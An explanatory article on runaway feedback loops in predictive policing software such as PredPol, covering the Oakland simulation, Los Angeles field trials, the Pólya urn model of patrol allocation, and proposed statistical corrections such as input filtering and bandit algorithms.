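# Runaway feedback loops: how predictive systems reinforce their own biased data

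## What is a runaway feedback loop, and is there evidence of one in policing?

A runaway feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's predictions determine what data it collects, and those data make its later predictions less accurate. Hiring software can fall into a similar cycle, because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Much of the research concerns predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The department adds the crimes that patrols find to its records, then uses those records to make its next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved for a simple mathematical model that this cycle can end with every patrol in one area, even when the areas differ little in crime.

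Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, each have 100 drug offences a month. Officers would find half of an area's offences if they spent all their time there, and proportionately fewer if they spent less. The department sends 80% of its patrols to A and 20% to B, so officers record 40 offences in A and 10 in B. All 50 records are accurate, but they show four times as much crime in A as in B. If the department divides next month's patrols in proportion to these records, A gets 80% again and the same error recurs. If it instead sends every patrol to the area with more recorded offences, A gets them all and B's offences disappear from the data.

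The true crime rate is how often crime happens in an area, whether or not anyone records it. In this example, it is 100 offences a month in both places. An area's patrol share is the fraction of patrols it receives. A discovered incident is a crime recorded because an officer was there to see it, and a reported incident is one recorded because a victim or resident told the police. Ensign and colleagues treat reported incidents as outside the loop, since a resident can call about a burglary whether or not a patrol car is near. However, people in some areas call less readily than in others, and drug possession seldom has a victim who would call.

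### What PredPol predicts

Most of the evidence concerns one commercial program, PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. It grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes it as the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. Its designers adapted a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, reasoning that a burglary temporarily makes another one nearby more likely.

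Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the method. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and computes for each box an expected rate of crime at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the background rate. It represents the lasting features of a place that attract crime, but the software estimates it from the records, so a box with many recorded crimes over the past year gets a high μ. The sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each of these crimes immediately raises the expected rate by θω, and the increase then fades at rate ω. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. With invented values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary immediately adds 0.03 crimes a day to the expected rate, and about half of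 that increase remains a week later.

Nobody can observe which recorded crimes were aftershocks, so the software must estimate this too. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and computes the probability that each crime belongs to the background or followed from a particular earlier crime. It then uses those probabilities to recompute μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In Los Angeles, it did this at four every morning, and officers received a map of the twenty boxes with the highest rates.

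The formula has no term for patrols. If two boxes have the same true crime rate but officers have recorded four times as many crimes in one of them, that box gets the higher forecast, and the software cannot attribute the difference to the officers. Mohler and colleagues note that the model does not account for police interrupting a chain of aftershocks. It also does not account for crimes that are recorded only because police were there. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will be discovered or reported, which can differ from where crime will happen.

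Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of Ensign's co-authors, told Vice that with earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere", so an earthquake is recorded wherever it strikes. Earthquake data would be comparable to police records only if seismologists moved most of their instruments each morning to the places that had shaken the day before.

### A simulated loop in Oakland

Researchers can find out how far police records depart from the true crime rate only by using a measure of crime that the police did not produce. Most crimes have no such local measure, but health agencies survey drug use. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used a computer to generate a synthetic population that matches the demographics of Oakland, California. They combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

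They compared these estimates with 2010 police records of drug crime. The arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged squares already over-represented in the records. Patrols that followed the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. In this first run, the forecasts reproduced the skew in the records, but there was no feedback loop because the simulated patrols added nothing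 to those records.

In a second run, Lum and Isaac raised the number of crimes observed in the targeted squares by 20% each day and fed the additions back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in those squares, relative to the rate elsewhere, diverged from its course in the first run. The forecasts placed more and more of the city's drug crime in squares that police were already patrolling.

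The 20% increase is an assumption that represents officers looking for extra arrests while on patrol. The simulation includes no deterrence to offset it, so patrols can only add to a square's crime record. The run shows how the algorithm responds if patrols raise the count of crimes, but Lum and Isaac did not measure how much real patrols raise it.

PredPol rejected the criticism, saying that it did not forecast drug crime. Defenders of the software added that it uses crime reports, not arrests. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol has also maintained that leaving race out of the data "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive systems. That last argument is weak when the racial makeup of the map squares differs so sharply.

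Lum answered the other two points in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) website. She wrote that the Oakland data included drug incidents that had led to no arrest, and that the article had simplified its description for general readers. She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare the police records with an outside estimate, but she expected the same result from any records that cover some areas more fully than others. She argued that anyone who thinks crime reports would have given a fair map must believe that police know about drug crime equally well everywhere but make arrests for it only in poor and minority neighbourhoods. She also pointed out that the second run does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if the records had been representative at first, the added crimes would have skewed them.

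Her reply answers the objection about arrests better than the one about drugs. A loop can form only if patrols change the number of crimes recorded, and they can do that far more easily for drug possession than for burglary or car theft, which police mostly learn about from victims. Forecasts of burglary and car theft are therefore less prone to a loop. In the model that Ensign and colleagues studied, reported incidents weaken the loop but don't remove it.

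### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzes data from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the PredPol algorithm separately mapped twenty boxes to patrol. A random draw decided which map the officers would get, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The analysis used 261 days with the analyst's map and 249 with the algorithm's.

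The table gives the arrests that Brantingham and colleagues counted. They scaled the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood from 70 days to 82 to match the number of days for the analyst.

| Division and group | Whole division, analyst's map | Whole division, algorithm's map | Inside boxes, analyst's map | Inside boxes, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, Black | 117 | 118 | 2 | 9 |
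| Foothill, Latino | 700 | 756 | 23 | 37 |
| Foothill, white | 199 | 218 | 8 | 15 |
| North Hollywood, Black | 241 | 228 | 9 | 15 |
| North Hollywood, Latino | 927 | 880 | 19 | 31 |
| North Hollywood, white | 446 | 423 | 6 | 11 |
| Southwest, Black | 1,887 | 1,818 | 71 | 158 |
| Southwest, Latino | 843 | 811 | 25 | 44 |
| Southwest, white | 110 | 73 | 6 | 6 |

The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The number of arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasting, since the algorithm's boxes also held two to three times as many recorded crimes. Arrests per crime did not change significantly in two divisions and fell in Foothill, from 14.9% to 8.5%.

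The comparison inside the boxes is based on few arrests. Most were in Southwest, where the Black share rose from 70% to 76%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. The ratio of arrests to recorded crimes can also miss an increase in arrests, because extra incidents that officers come across in a box can raise both counts and leave the ratio steady.

In the published article, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders and directors of PredPol. They also limit their conclusion to forecasts based on reports of the kinds of crime they studied. For systems that use arrests or crimes where officers have discretion, they write that "pessimism may be warranted".

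Even a larger trial of this design would not have tested for a feedback loop. A loop builds up over time, as patrols alter the crime records and those records alter the forecasts for months afterwards. Each morning, the algorithm in Los Angeles used the past 365 days of crime records, regardless of which map officers had carried on those days. Anything Monday's patrols added under the algorithm's map was still in the records on Tuesday, when officers might carry the analyst's map, and the analyst could consult those records too. Comparing the two kinds of day cancels out anything they have in common, including a distortion that has built up in the shared records. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not guarantee that treatment and control days were independent. The Foothill experiment was also short, ending after 172 days, when more than half of the algorithm's 365-day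 window still predated it.

Patrols also deter crime, which reduces the number of crimes recorded. In the draft paper *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) estimated the net effect in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used to make their daytime PredPol maps. The software kept computing boxes the old way as well, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had on their maps with boxes that the same method had picked but officers were not told to patrol. She had no data on where the patrol cars went.

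Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%, when a box was on the map. Traffic incidents, which an officer usually has to be present to notice, rose by 0.8 per 1,000, though the statistical evidence is weak. Calls about gunshots, which PredPol used as an input, also rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. Patrols that mainly deter crime reduce the number of incidents recorded in an area, which should lower its forecast, while patrols that mainly discover crime add to the record and strengthen the case for sending more patrols.

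The effects on arrests differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes on the map, with no comparable fall for Black people. This gap was clearer once Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019). Traffic arrests of Black people rose, but the evidence for this was also weak.

Her data also give some idea of how long patrols stayed in the same places. Of the 1,924 boxes that the original forecasts picked at least once in 286 day shifts, 83% were picked on 30 shifts or fewer, and about 6% on more than 100. Most boxes were therefore picked only occasionally, but patrols could still have stayed in the same neighbourhood if the forecasts alternated between neighbouring boxes.

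None of the studies cited here tracked a feedback loop in a real deployment. Ensign and colleagues write that predictive policing systems "have been empirically shown" to be susceptible to runaway loops, but the work they cite for this is the Oakland simulation. The largest set of real forecasts comes from The Markup, whose journalists analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for dozens of US agencies in *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021). They found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it did not. A loop could produce that pattern, but so could a skew in the original records that never grew, or a real difference in crime, and the forecasts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Sankin (2023) compared Geolitica's forecasts for a New Jersey department with crimes reported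 to its police and found that fewer than 1% of the forecasts were correct, but did not test for a loop.

The number of police departments using such software in 2026 is uncertain. Jabri reports that almost sixty US cities used PredPol in 2015, but another company has since acquired its maker, Geolitica. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker suggested that such AI-driven forecasts could become a built-in part of general police software.

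## Why does the loop run away even when every recorded crime is real?

In the two-neighbourhood example, dividing patrols in proportion to accurate records repeated the same error each month. Ensign and colleagues worked out the long-run effect of this rule using an urn model, in which coloured balls represent recorded crimes.

### The urn model

In a simple model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each morning, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and spends the day in the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With 60 A balls and 40 B balls, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A, and finding a crime there raises the next day's chance to 61 in 101, or about 60.4%.

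Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) traces it to a 1923 paper by Eggenberger and Pólya, who used it as a simple model of contagious disease.

Ensign and colleagues begin with these assumptions:

- The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the balls.
- The records contain only a count of crimes, with no dates, types of crime or information about residents.
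- Officers discover crime at the true crime rate of the area they visit, so every ball represents a real crime and neither area's crimes are easier to find.
- All records are discovered incidents, so an area adds nothing to the urn on days without a patrol.

The model also keeps the true crime rates fixed, which means that patrols do not deter crime.

The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues justify this goal by imagining a force just large enough to stop all crime, which would succeed if it divided its officers this way. A department could choose another goal, but this one gives a definite standard for judging the outcome.

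Most of these assumptions favour the software. Real records are less accurate, and the officer always keeps some chance of visiting both areas.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose first that a visit is equally likely to find a crime in either area. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so the crime rate affects only how fast balls accumulate. If A has 60 of the 100 balls, the next record comes from A with probability 0.6. A's share then becomes 61/101 with probability 0.6 or 60/101 with probability 0.4. Its expected share is still exactly 60%, so new records leave the imbalance unchanged on average.

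Chance still moves the share up and down, but each new ball moves it less than the one before, and eventually it settles. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the distribution of the value it settles on. If the urn starts with a balls for A and b balls for B, A's long-run share x is a random draw from the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to

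x^(a−1) (1−x)^(b−1)

The mean of this distribution is a/(a + b), which is A's share at the start.

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance that the first two records both come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance that both come from B is also 1/3, and so is the chance of one from each. After any number of records, every possible split is still equally likely. A few early discoveries largely determine the outcome, and there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols, even though the areas have equal crime and the urn started out balanced.

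With more starting balls, the long-run share depends less on chance and more on the initial records. Ensign and colleagues started with 609 and 379 past incidents from the two Oakland areas with the most records. If those areas had equal crime rates, the correct share for the first area would be 50%. Its long-run share would instead average 61.6% and fall between 58.6% and 64.7% in 95% of cases, so reaching 50% would be practically impossible.

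The patrol rule causes this. If the officer chose an area each morning by tossing a fair coin, both areas would produce records at the same rate, and each area's share of the balls would approach 50% from any starting point.

### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose, as in one of the paper's examples, that police find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 52.4% of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the patrols. Suppose it already has that share of the balls. Each day, the chance of a new record is 0.524 × 0.11 = 0.0576 from B and 0.476 × 0.10 = 0.0476 from A. B therefore supplies 54.8% of new records, and its share of the balls begins to rise above 52.4%. The difference in crime is counted twice, because B gets more visits and each visit is more likely to produce a record.

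The same calculation works for any division of the balls. Let x be A's share, and let λ_A and λ_B be the true crime rates. The direction in which x tends to move is given by

f(x) = xλ_A − x[xλ_A + (1−x)λ_B] = (λ_A − λ_B) x(1−x)

The first term, xλ_A, is the expected number of new A balls per day, and the square brackets contain the expected number of new balls of both colours. If f(x) is negative, A's share of the new balls is smaller than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn tends to fall.

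With rates of 10% and 11%, the drift in A's share x is f(x) = −0.01x(1−x). This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to fall. The share can settle only where f(x) is zero, at 0 or 1, and near 1 the drift pushes it back down. A general theorem from Renlund confirms that A's share falls to 0 with probability 1. The number of starting balls doesn't affect this limit, as long as each area has at least one.

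The officer never stops visiting A altogether, but the visits become steadily rarer, and B's share of patrols approaches 100%. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, points out that the area with less crime keeps gaining records indefinitely, even as its share approaches zero.

The theorem does not establish how long this takes. Expected growth gives a rough estimate, though this calculation is not in the paper. On average, each B ball leads to new balls 1.1 times as fast as each A ball. When the number of B balls has grown by a factor of k, the number of A balls has therefore grown by a factor of k^(10/11), and the ratio of B balls to A balls has grown by a factor of only k^(1/11). This agrees with a theorem in Pemantle's survey that the number of balls of one colour grows as a fixed power of the number of the other.

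For A's share to fall from a half to a tenth, B must go from as many balls as A to nine times as many. That would require B's balls to grow in number by a factor of 9^11, or about 31 billion. A fall from 50% to 40% requires a factor of about 86, so if each area started with 500 balls, B would need about 43,000. The calculation ignores chance, which can move the share much faster when the urn holds only a few balls. Larger differences in crime also move it faster. But for areas as similar as these, the all-or-nothing outcome is too remote to matter to any police department that keeps all its records.

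### Preserving a bias and exaggerating a difference

When crime rates are equal, the loop on average preserves the bias in the initial records, and chance can create a new bias if there are few records. When the rates differ, the loop erases the initial bias in the long run but exaggerates the real difference. An area with 52.4% of the crime eventually gets 100% of the patrols, even if it started with hardly any. Summaries of the paper often confuse these two results.

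The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by describing police as returning to the same neighbourhoods "regardless of the true crime rate". That is a fair description when the crime rates are equal, because the starting balls and chance determine the outcome. When the rates are unequal, they determine which area gets the patrols, but the size of the gap does not affect the final division. University at Buffalo's *Feedback Loops* (2025), a set of lecture slides, teaches the model with unequal rates only, so its result does not show how past bias could last forever.

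The crime rates determine which criticism of predictive policing the model can support. It can support the claim that the software locks in past over-policing only if the rates are equal, or so close that the difference has no time to take effect. The claim that the software turns a small difference in crime into a total difference in policing requires unequal rates and a very long time.

In practice, nearly equal rates behave like equal ones. Suppose B, with the 11% rate, starts with only a fifth of the balls because police neglected it in the past. In the limit B gets every patrol, but its number of balls must first grow by a factor of 4^11, or about four million, to match A's. The old bias would therefore persist for as long as a department used the software.

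### Adding reported incidents

Reported incidents arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues include them by giving discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, with the two adding up to 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime, and let r_A and r_B be the rates at which residents report it. The replacement matrix lists the expected additions to the urn, which can now be fractions of a ball:

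| Officer visits | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | w_d d_A + w_r r_A | w_r r_B |
| B | w_r r_A | w_d d_B + w_r r_B |

A's share again tends to move in the direction of f(x), the expected new A balls minus x times all the expected new balls. With this matrix, f(x) is a quadratic:

f(x) = w_d(d_B − d_A)x² − [w_d(d_B − d_A) + w_r(r_A + r_B)]x + w_r r_A

For the two Oakland areas with the most records, Ensign and colleagues used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Assume that officers and residents both record crime at these true rates, and give each source a weight of 0.5. A visit to A then adds 3.69 balls for A and 1.41 for B on average, while a visit to B adds 1.845 for A and 2.82 for B. The share settles where

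−0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is

x = [−2.82 + √(2.82² + 4 × 0.435 × 1.845)] / (2 × 0.435) ≈ 0.599

In the long run, A therefore receives about 59.9% of patrols, while its true share of crime is 56.7%. If the system used only discovered incidents, A would receive 100% of patrols. Including reported incidents reduces the error to about three percentage points.

The paper ends its analysis with a simpler approximate formula that would give about 65% here. Ensign and colleagues obtained it by expanding the square root and keeping only the first term. The next term is of the same order as the error they were trying to estimate, so dropping it overstates the effect of feedback. If s is A's true share of crime and both sources are accurate, keeping both terms gives

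error ≈ (w_d / w_r) × s(1−s)(2s−1)

For the Oakland rates this is 3.3 percentage points, close to the exact 3.2. The error is zero when the areas have equal crime, and small again when nearly all the crime is in one area. With equal weights, the exact solution is always within about 7 percentage points of the true share.

The weights matter a great deal. Solving the same quadratic for the Oakland rates with other weights gives these long-run shares:

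| Weight on reported incidents | A's long-run patrol share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Reported incidents also change the result for equal crime rates. If they have any weight and residents of both areas report equally well, both patrol shares approach the correct 50% from any starting point. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the correction is fairly quick, since the remaining error halves each time the number of balls roughly triples. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, equal weights would give B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, instead of 100%. Ensign and colleagues conclude that feedback is much less of a problem when crime rates are similar, but this is true of the long-run share only if the records include reported incidents.

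All of this depends on accurate reporting. If areas A and B have equal crime but people in B report it half as often, A's long-run share is two thirds, whatever the weight on reports. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

### Simulations with Oakland data

PredPol gives older crimes less weight and uses records from a limited period, whereas the basic urn keeps every ball. Ensign and colleagues therefore considered an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They knew of no theorem for this version, so they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each for each of two pairs of areas.

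The first pair was the two Oakland areas with the most records, called Top1 and Top2, and the second was Top1 and a randomly chosen area. Each area started with one ball per past incident, which gave 609 for Top1, 379 for Top2 and 7 for the random area. Their daily crime rates, estimated from the drug-use data that Lum and Isaac had used, were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. Based on these rates, Top1 should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pair and 61.0% in the second.

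When the simulations used only discovered incidents, they moved towards sending every patrol to Top1 in both pairs. When they weighted discovered and reported incidents equally, the error was smaller, but the patrol shares still settled at the wrong values. The quadratic puts these shares at 59.9% for the first pair and 65.9% for the second. Decay should not change them much, because it removes balls of both colours at the same rate.

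Decay speeds up the loop with discovered incidents. The urn soon levels off at about 350 balls, as new records balance the disappearing ones, so each new ball has more influence than it would in an urn that kept growing. With one visit a day, the expected-growth calculation gives Top1 a share of about 94% against Top2 after 1,000 days, compared with about 70% without decay. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without decay, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure unless they ran that version for longer or with more visits. Decay also changes the result when crime rates are equal. Once an area's last ball disappears, the officer can never draw that colour again, so chance alone will eventually send every patrol to one area.

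The simulations provide little evidence about whether the loop can erase an initial bias. In each pair, Top1 had both the higher crime rate and more starting balls, so both influences always favored it. Against the random area, it began with 98.9% of the balls, so its share could barely grow. A better test would start Top1 with 379 balls and Top2 with 609. Based on expected growth without decay, Top1 would then need about four years of daily patrols to catch up.

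## Can the loop be stopped by correcting the data?

In the urn model, the number of incidents discovered in an area is proportional to its true crime rate multiplied by its patrol share, so a correction has to cancel the patrol share. Ensign and colleagues do this with an input filter that randomly discards discovered incidents, more often in areas where patrols are more likely.

### The input filter

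When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. Let x again be A's share of the balls. The officer goes to A with probability x and finds a crime there with probability λ_A, and the second ball belongs to B with probability 1 − x. The expected additions per day are

A: x(1−x)λ_A

B: x(1−x)λ_B

The factor x(1−x) is the same for both areas, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever the urn holds. Each record that passes the filter therefore has the same fixed probability of coming from B, and the urn's colours approach the ratio of the true crime rates from any starting mix that includes both. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's patrol share approaches 52.4% instead of 100%.

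Now suppose A has 90% of the balls and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Without the filter, A supplies 0.09 records a day on average and B supplies 0.01. The filter discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves 0.009 a day from each. The new records are balanced, but the department throws away 82% of its accurate records, keeping only 0.018 a day out of 0.10.

The old records stay in the urn, and new ones can only dilute them. If the urn starts with 90 A balls and 10 B balls, bringing A's share down to 60% takes about 300 filtered records. At one visit a day, collecting them would take about 20 years, based on expected growth. Adding officers or dropping old records, as PredPol does, would shorten the wait.

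### Inverse-probability weighting

The filter is a variant of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected. Ensign and colleagues trace the idea to an estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. A simpler method is to divide the crimes found in each area by the number of visits.

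The table compares these methods over 1,000 days, with the chance of a visit held at 90% for A and 10% for B, so officers would make about 900 visits to A and 100 to B.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 90 | 10 |
| Input filter (keep 10% of A's records, 90% of B's) | 9 | 9 |
| Inverse-probability weighting (divide by 0.9 and 0.1) | 100 | 100 |
| Crimes divided by visits | 10% | 10% |

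Dividing crime counts by patrol visits uses every record, but the department must log its patrols and the forecasting program must accept rates. The filter produces an ordinary list of crimes, so a department could use that list with commercial software it cannot change.

No method adds information about B. Ten crimes in 100 visits could easily have been 7 or 13, which would have made B's weighted count 70 or 130. The filter also makes the figure for A about as uncertain as B's, because it discards 81 of A's 90 records.

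### Adding reported incidents

Reported incidents do not depend on patrols in this model, so they need no filter. If the department filters only the discovered incidents and adds the reported ones unchanged, the expected additions are

A: λ_A[w_d x(1−x) + w_r]

B: λ_B[w_d x(1−x) + w_r]

The brackets are identical, and the urn again approaches the true shares. Ensign and colleagues conclude instead that unchanged reports would lead the urn to an incorrect rate, so they raise the weight on reports from the unvisited area from w_r to 1.

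That change would be enough without the filter, since the expected additions would then be λ_A and λ_B every day. The paper recommends using it with the filter, and the two together overcorrect. With equal weights, the busier of the two Oakland areas with the most records would end up with about 55.2% of patrols instead of 56.7%. An error this small is easy to miss in a simulation, and Ensign and colleagues report that their corrected urns appeared to settle at the true values.

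### The test on PredPol

Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's published algorithm, using the same two pairs of Oakland areas and the same crime rates as in their urn simulations. Each day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for both areas in a pair. Police then went to one of the two, chosen at random with probability proportional to its predicted rate. The filter kept each incident they discovered with a probability equal to the other area's share of the predicted crime.

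Each version ran 300 times for a simulated year. Without the filter, the patrol share of the area with the most records varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct 56.7% or 61.0%. With the filter, the share still fluctuated, but around the correct value. The filter probably adds to the fluctuation because it discards half of the discovered incidents even when patrols are evenly divided.

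The unfiltered algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many reported incidents added to the data, while the corrected version appeared to approach the right shares.

### Conditions the filter needs

The filter depends on patrols being drawn at random, as they were in the test. In the Los Angeles experiment, the algorithm's map showed the twenty highest-ranked boxes, so a box's chance of being on that map was either one or zero. If officers never visit a box, they discover no incidents there, and weighting cannot produce an estimate without records.

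A department could fix this by reserving some patrols for randomly chosen places. Suppose a city has 1,000 boxes and sends 18 of its 20 daily patrols to the top-ranked boxes and two to boxes drawn at random from the other 982. Patrols would visit each of those 982 boxes about once every 16 months, and inverse-probability weighting would count a single crime found there as 491, so the estimates would be unbiased but extremely erratic.

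Exploration also takes patrols away from places where they are known to be useful. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) studies this trade-off for rangers protecting wildlife from poachers. It treats patrol planning as a multi-armed bandit, a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A standard bandit method would eventually learn the best patrols, but poachers would kill animals in the meantime. The paper's algorithm aims to perform well in the short term too, and it improved results on poaching data from Cambodia.

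The second-ball rule fails with more than two areas, although Ensign and colleagues expected it to generalise. The rule keeps a record from an area with patrol share p with probability 1 − p, which cancels the effect of p only when there are two areas. If three areas have crime in the ratio 3:2:1, the rule leads in the long run to patrol shares of 60%, 40% and zero, but the correct shares are 50%, 33% and 17%. To restore the correct ratio, the department would have to keep each record with a probability inversely proportional to p. But if one area has a very small patrol share, the filter must then discard nearly all records from the others.

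Even a correct filter recovers only the rate at which officers discover crime. If areas A and B have equal crime but officers find twice as much of it per visit in A, then A's share of patrols approaches two thirds. If patrols also deter crimes that officers would otherwise have recorded, the filtered data understate how much crime would return once the patrols left.

Modern systems also use data that patrols do not generate, such as weather, public events and the locations of liquor shops. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) write that it is unclear whether the filter applies to such systems. Two of the five researchers work for SoundThinking, which sells such a system. Extra inputs do not remove the problem, because the software still uses crime records to learn how those inputs relate to crime. If patrols concentrate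 around liquor shops, the records will exaggerate the link between liquor shops and crime. Filtering could still help, but the urn model does not guarantee that it would work for this kind of software.

### Learning from incomplete counts

A department could use a method that accounts for what officers were able to see, rather than correcting the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, assume that each officer can catch one crime a day. Since the department cannot count the uncaught crimes it wants to minimise, it can instead count the officers who caught nothing.

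Suppose three areas have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers. Two officers are idle, meaning they catch nothing, and five crimes go uncaught. If the department had sent 1, 1 and 2 officers, none would have been idle and three crimes would have gone uncaught. Both counts fall by two. They always change by the same amount, because uncaught crimes equal total crimes minus total officers plus idle officers, and the deployment affects only the number of idle officers. The department can therefore compare deployments by counting only idle officers.

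This allowed Ensign and colleagues to apply existing bandit algorithms, which choose deployments partly at random. They measured performance by regret, the number of extra crimes missed compared with the best fixed deployment in hindsight. For k officers, d areas and T days, expected regret grows no faster than kd√(kT), even if crime rates change. Average regret per day therefore shrinks towards zero, and its upper bound halves each time T quadruples. If residents reported every crime, the bound would improve to kd√(T log k), again without requiring fixed crime rates. This bound grows more slowly with the number of officers but at the same rate over time.

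*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that each officer catches one crime if any remain. If ten officers catch seven crimes, the department knows that there were seven, but if they catch ten, it knows only that there were at least ten. Statisticians call the second figure a censored count. An ordinary average would treat both figures as complete and underestimate crime wherever officers were fully occupied.

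Their algorithm starts by spreading officers evenly. After each day, it estimates every district's crime rate from all the counts so far, treating censored counts as minimums. It then computes the deployment that would catch the most crimes, subject to a chosen fairness limit on how much an offender's chance of being caught may differ between districts. If that would leave any district without officers, the algorithm repeats the previous day's deployment, so no district drops out of the data.

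Elzayn and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best fair deployment if daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, without one, two districts could look the same on ordinary days and differ only on rare days with enormous numbers of crimes. Any algorithm that guaranteed a strict standard of fairness would then sometimes have to send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents.

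They tested the algorithm on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016, which averaged about 564 a day. With 500 officers and a fairness limit of five percentage points, it reached the best deployment under the Poisson model well before the end of a 2,000-day simulation. It still underestimated crime in every district, but by such similar proportions that the deployment was right. The fairness limit also did little to reduce the number of crimes caught. With 400 officers, a deployment that allowed a difference of four percentage points caught as many crimes as an unconstrained one. However, the simulation treated reported crimes as all the crimes there were, and it assumed that officers find a crime whenever one is available, which real officers do not.

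### The goal of patrol

Whether a concentration of patrols counts as an error depends on what the patrols are for. Elzayn and colleagues also consider officers who stop people at random. Suppose two areas have equal populations, and a stop finds an offence 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Three reasonable goals then give three different answers:

| Goal | B's patrol share |
|---|---|
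| Match each area's share of crime | 52.4% |
| Find as many offences as possible | 100% |
| Give offenders in both areas the same chance of being caught | 50% |

If the goal is to find the most offences, sending every officer to B is correct, and the unfiltered urn eventually does this. But the gain is small, because sending everyone to B finds 11 offences per 100 stops, while patrolling in proportion to crime finds about 10.5. Even that gain depends on the hundredth officer in B finding as much as the first. If extra officers find less, spreading them out can find more.

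The urn model is a poor way to maximise discoveries, because an old bias can keep most patrols in the area with less crime. Even a department with no other goal would need some exploration to learn which area had more crime.

In their second paper, Ensign and colleagues similarly distinguish catching crime from learning crime rates, and describe PredPol as designed to learn the rates. By that standard, a forecast that puts all the crime in B is wrong even if it produces the most arrests.

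### Training on victims' reports alone

Software companies have proposed a simpler way to avoid the loop: leaving out discovered incidents. A field trial in Pittsburgh took this approach, basing its forecasts on selected offence reports and emergency calls and excluding arrests and drug possession. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the trial's report, warns that these data are probably less biased than arrests but "not necessarily unbiased".

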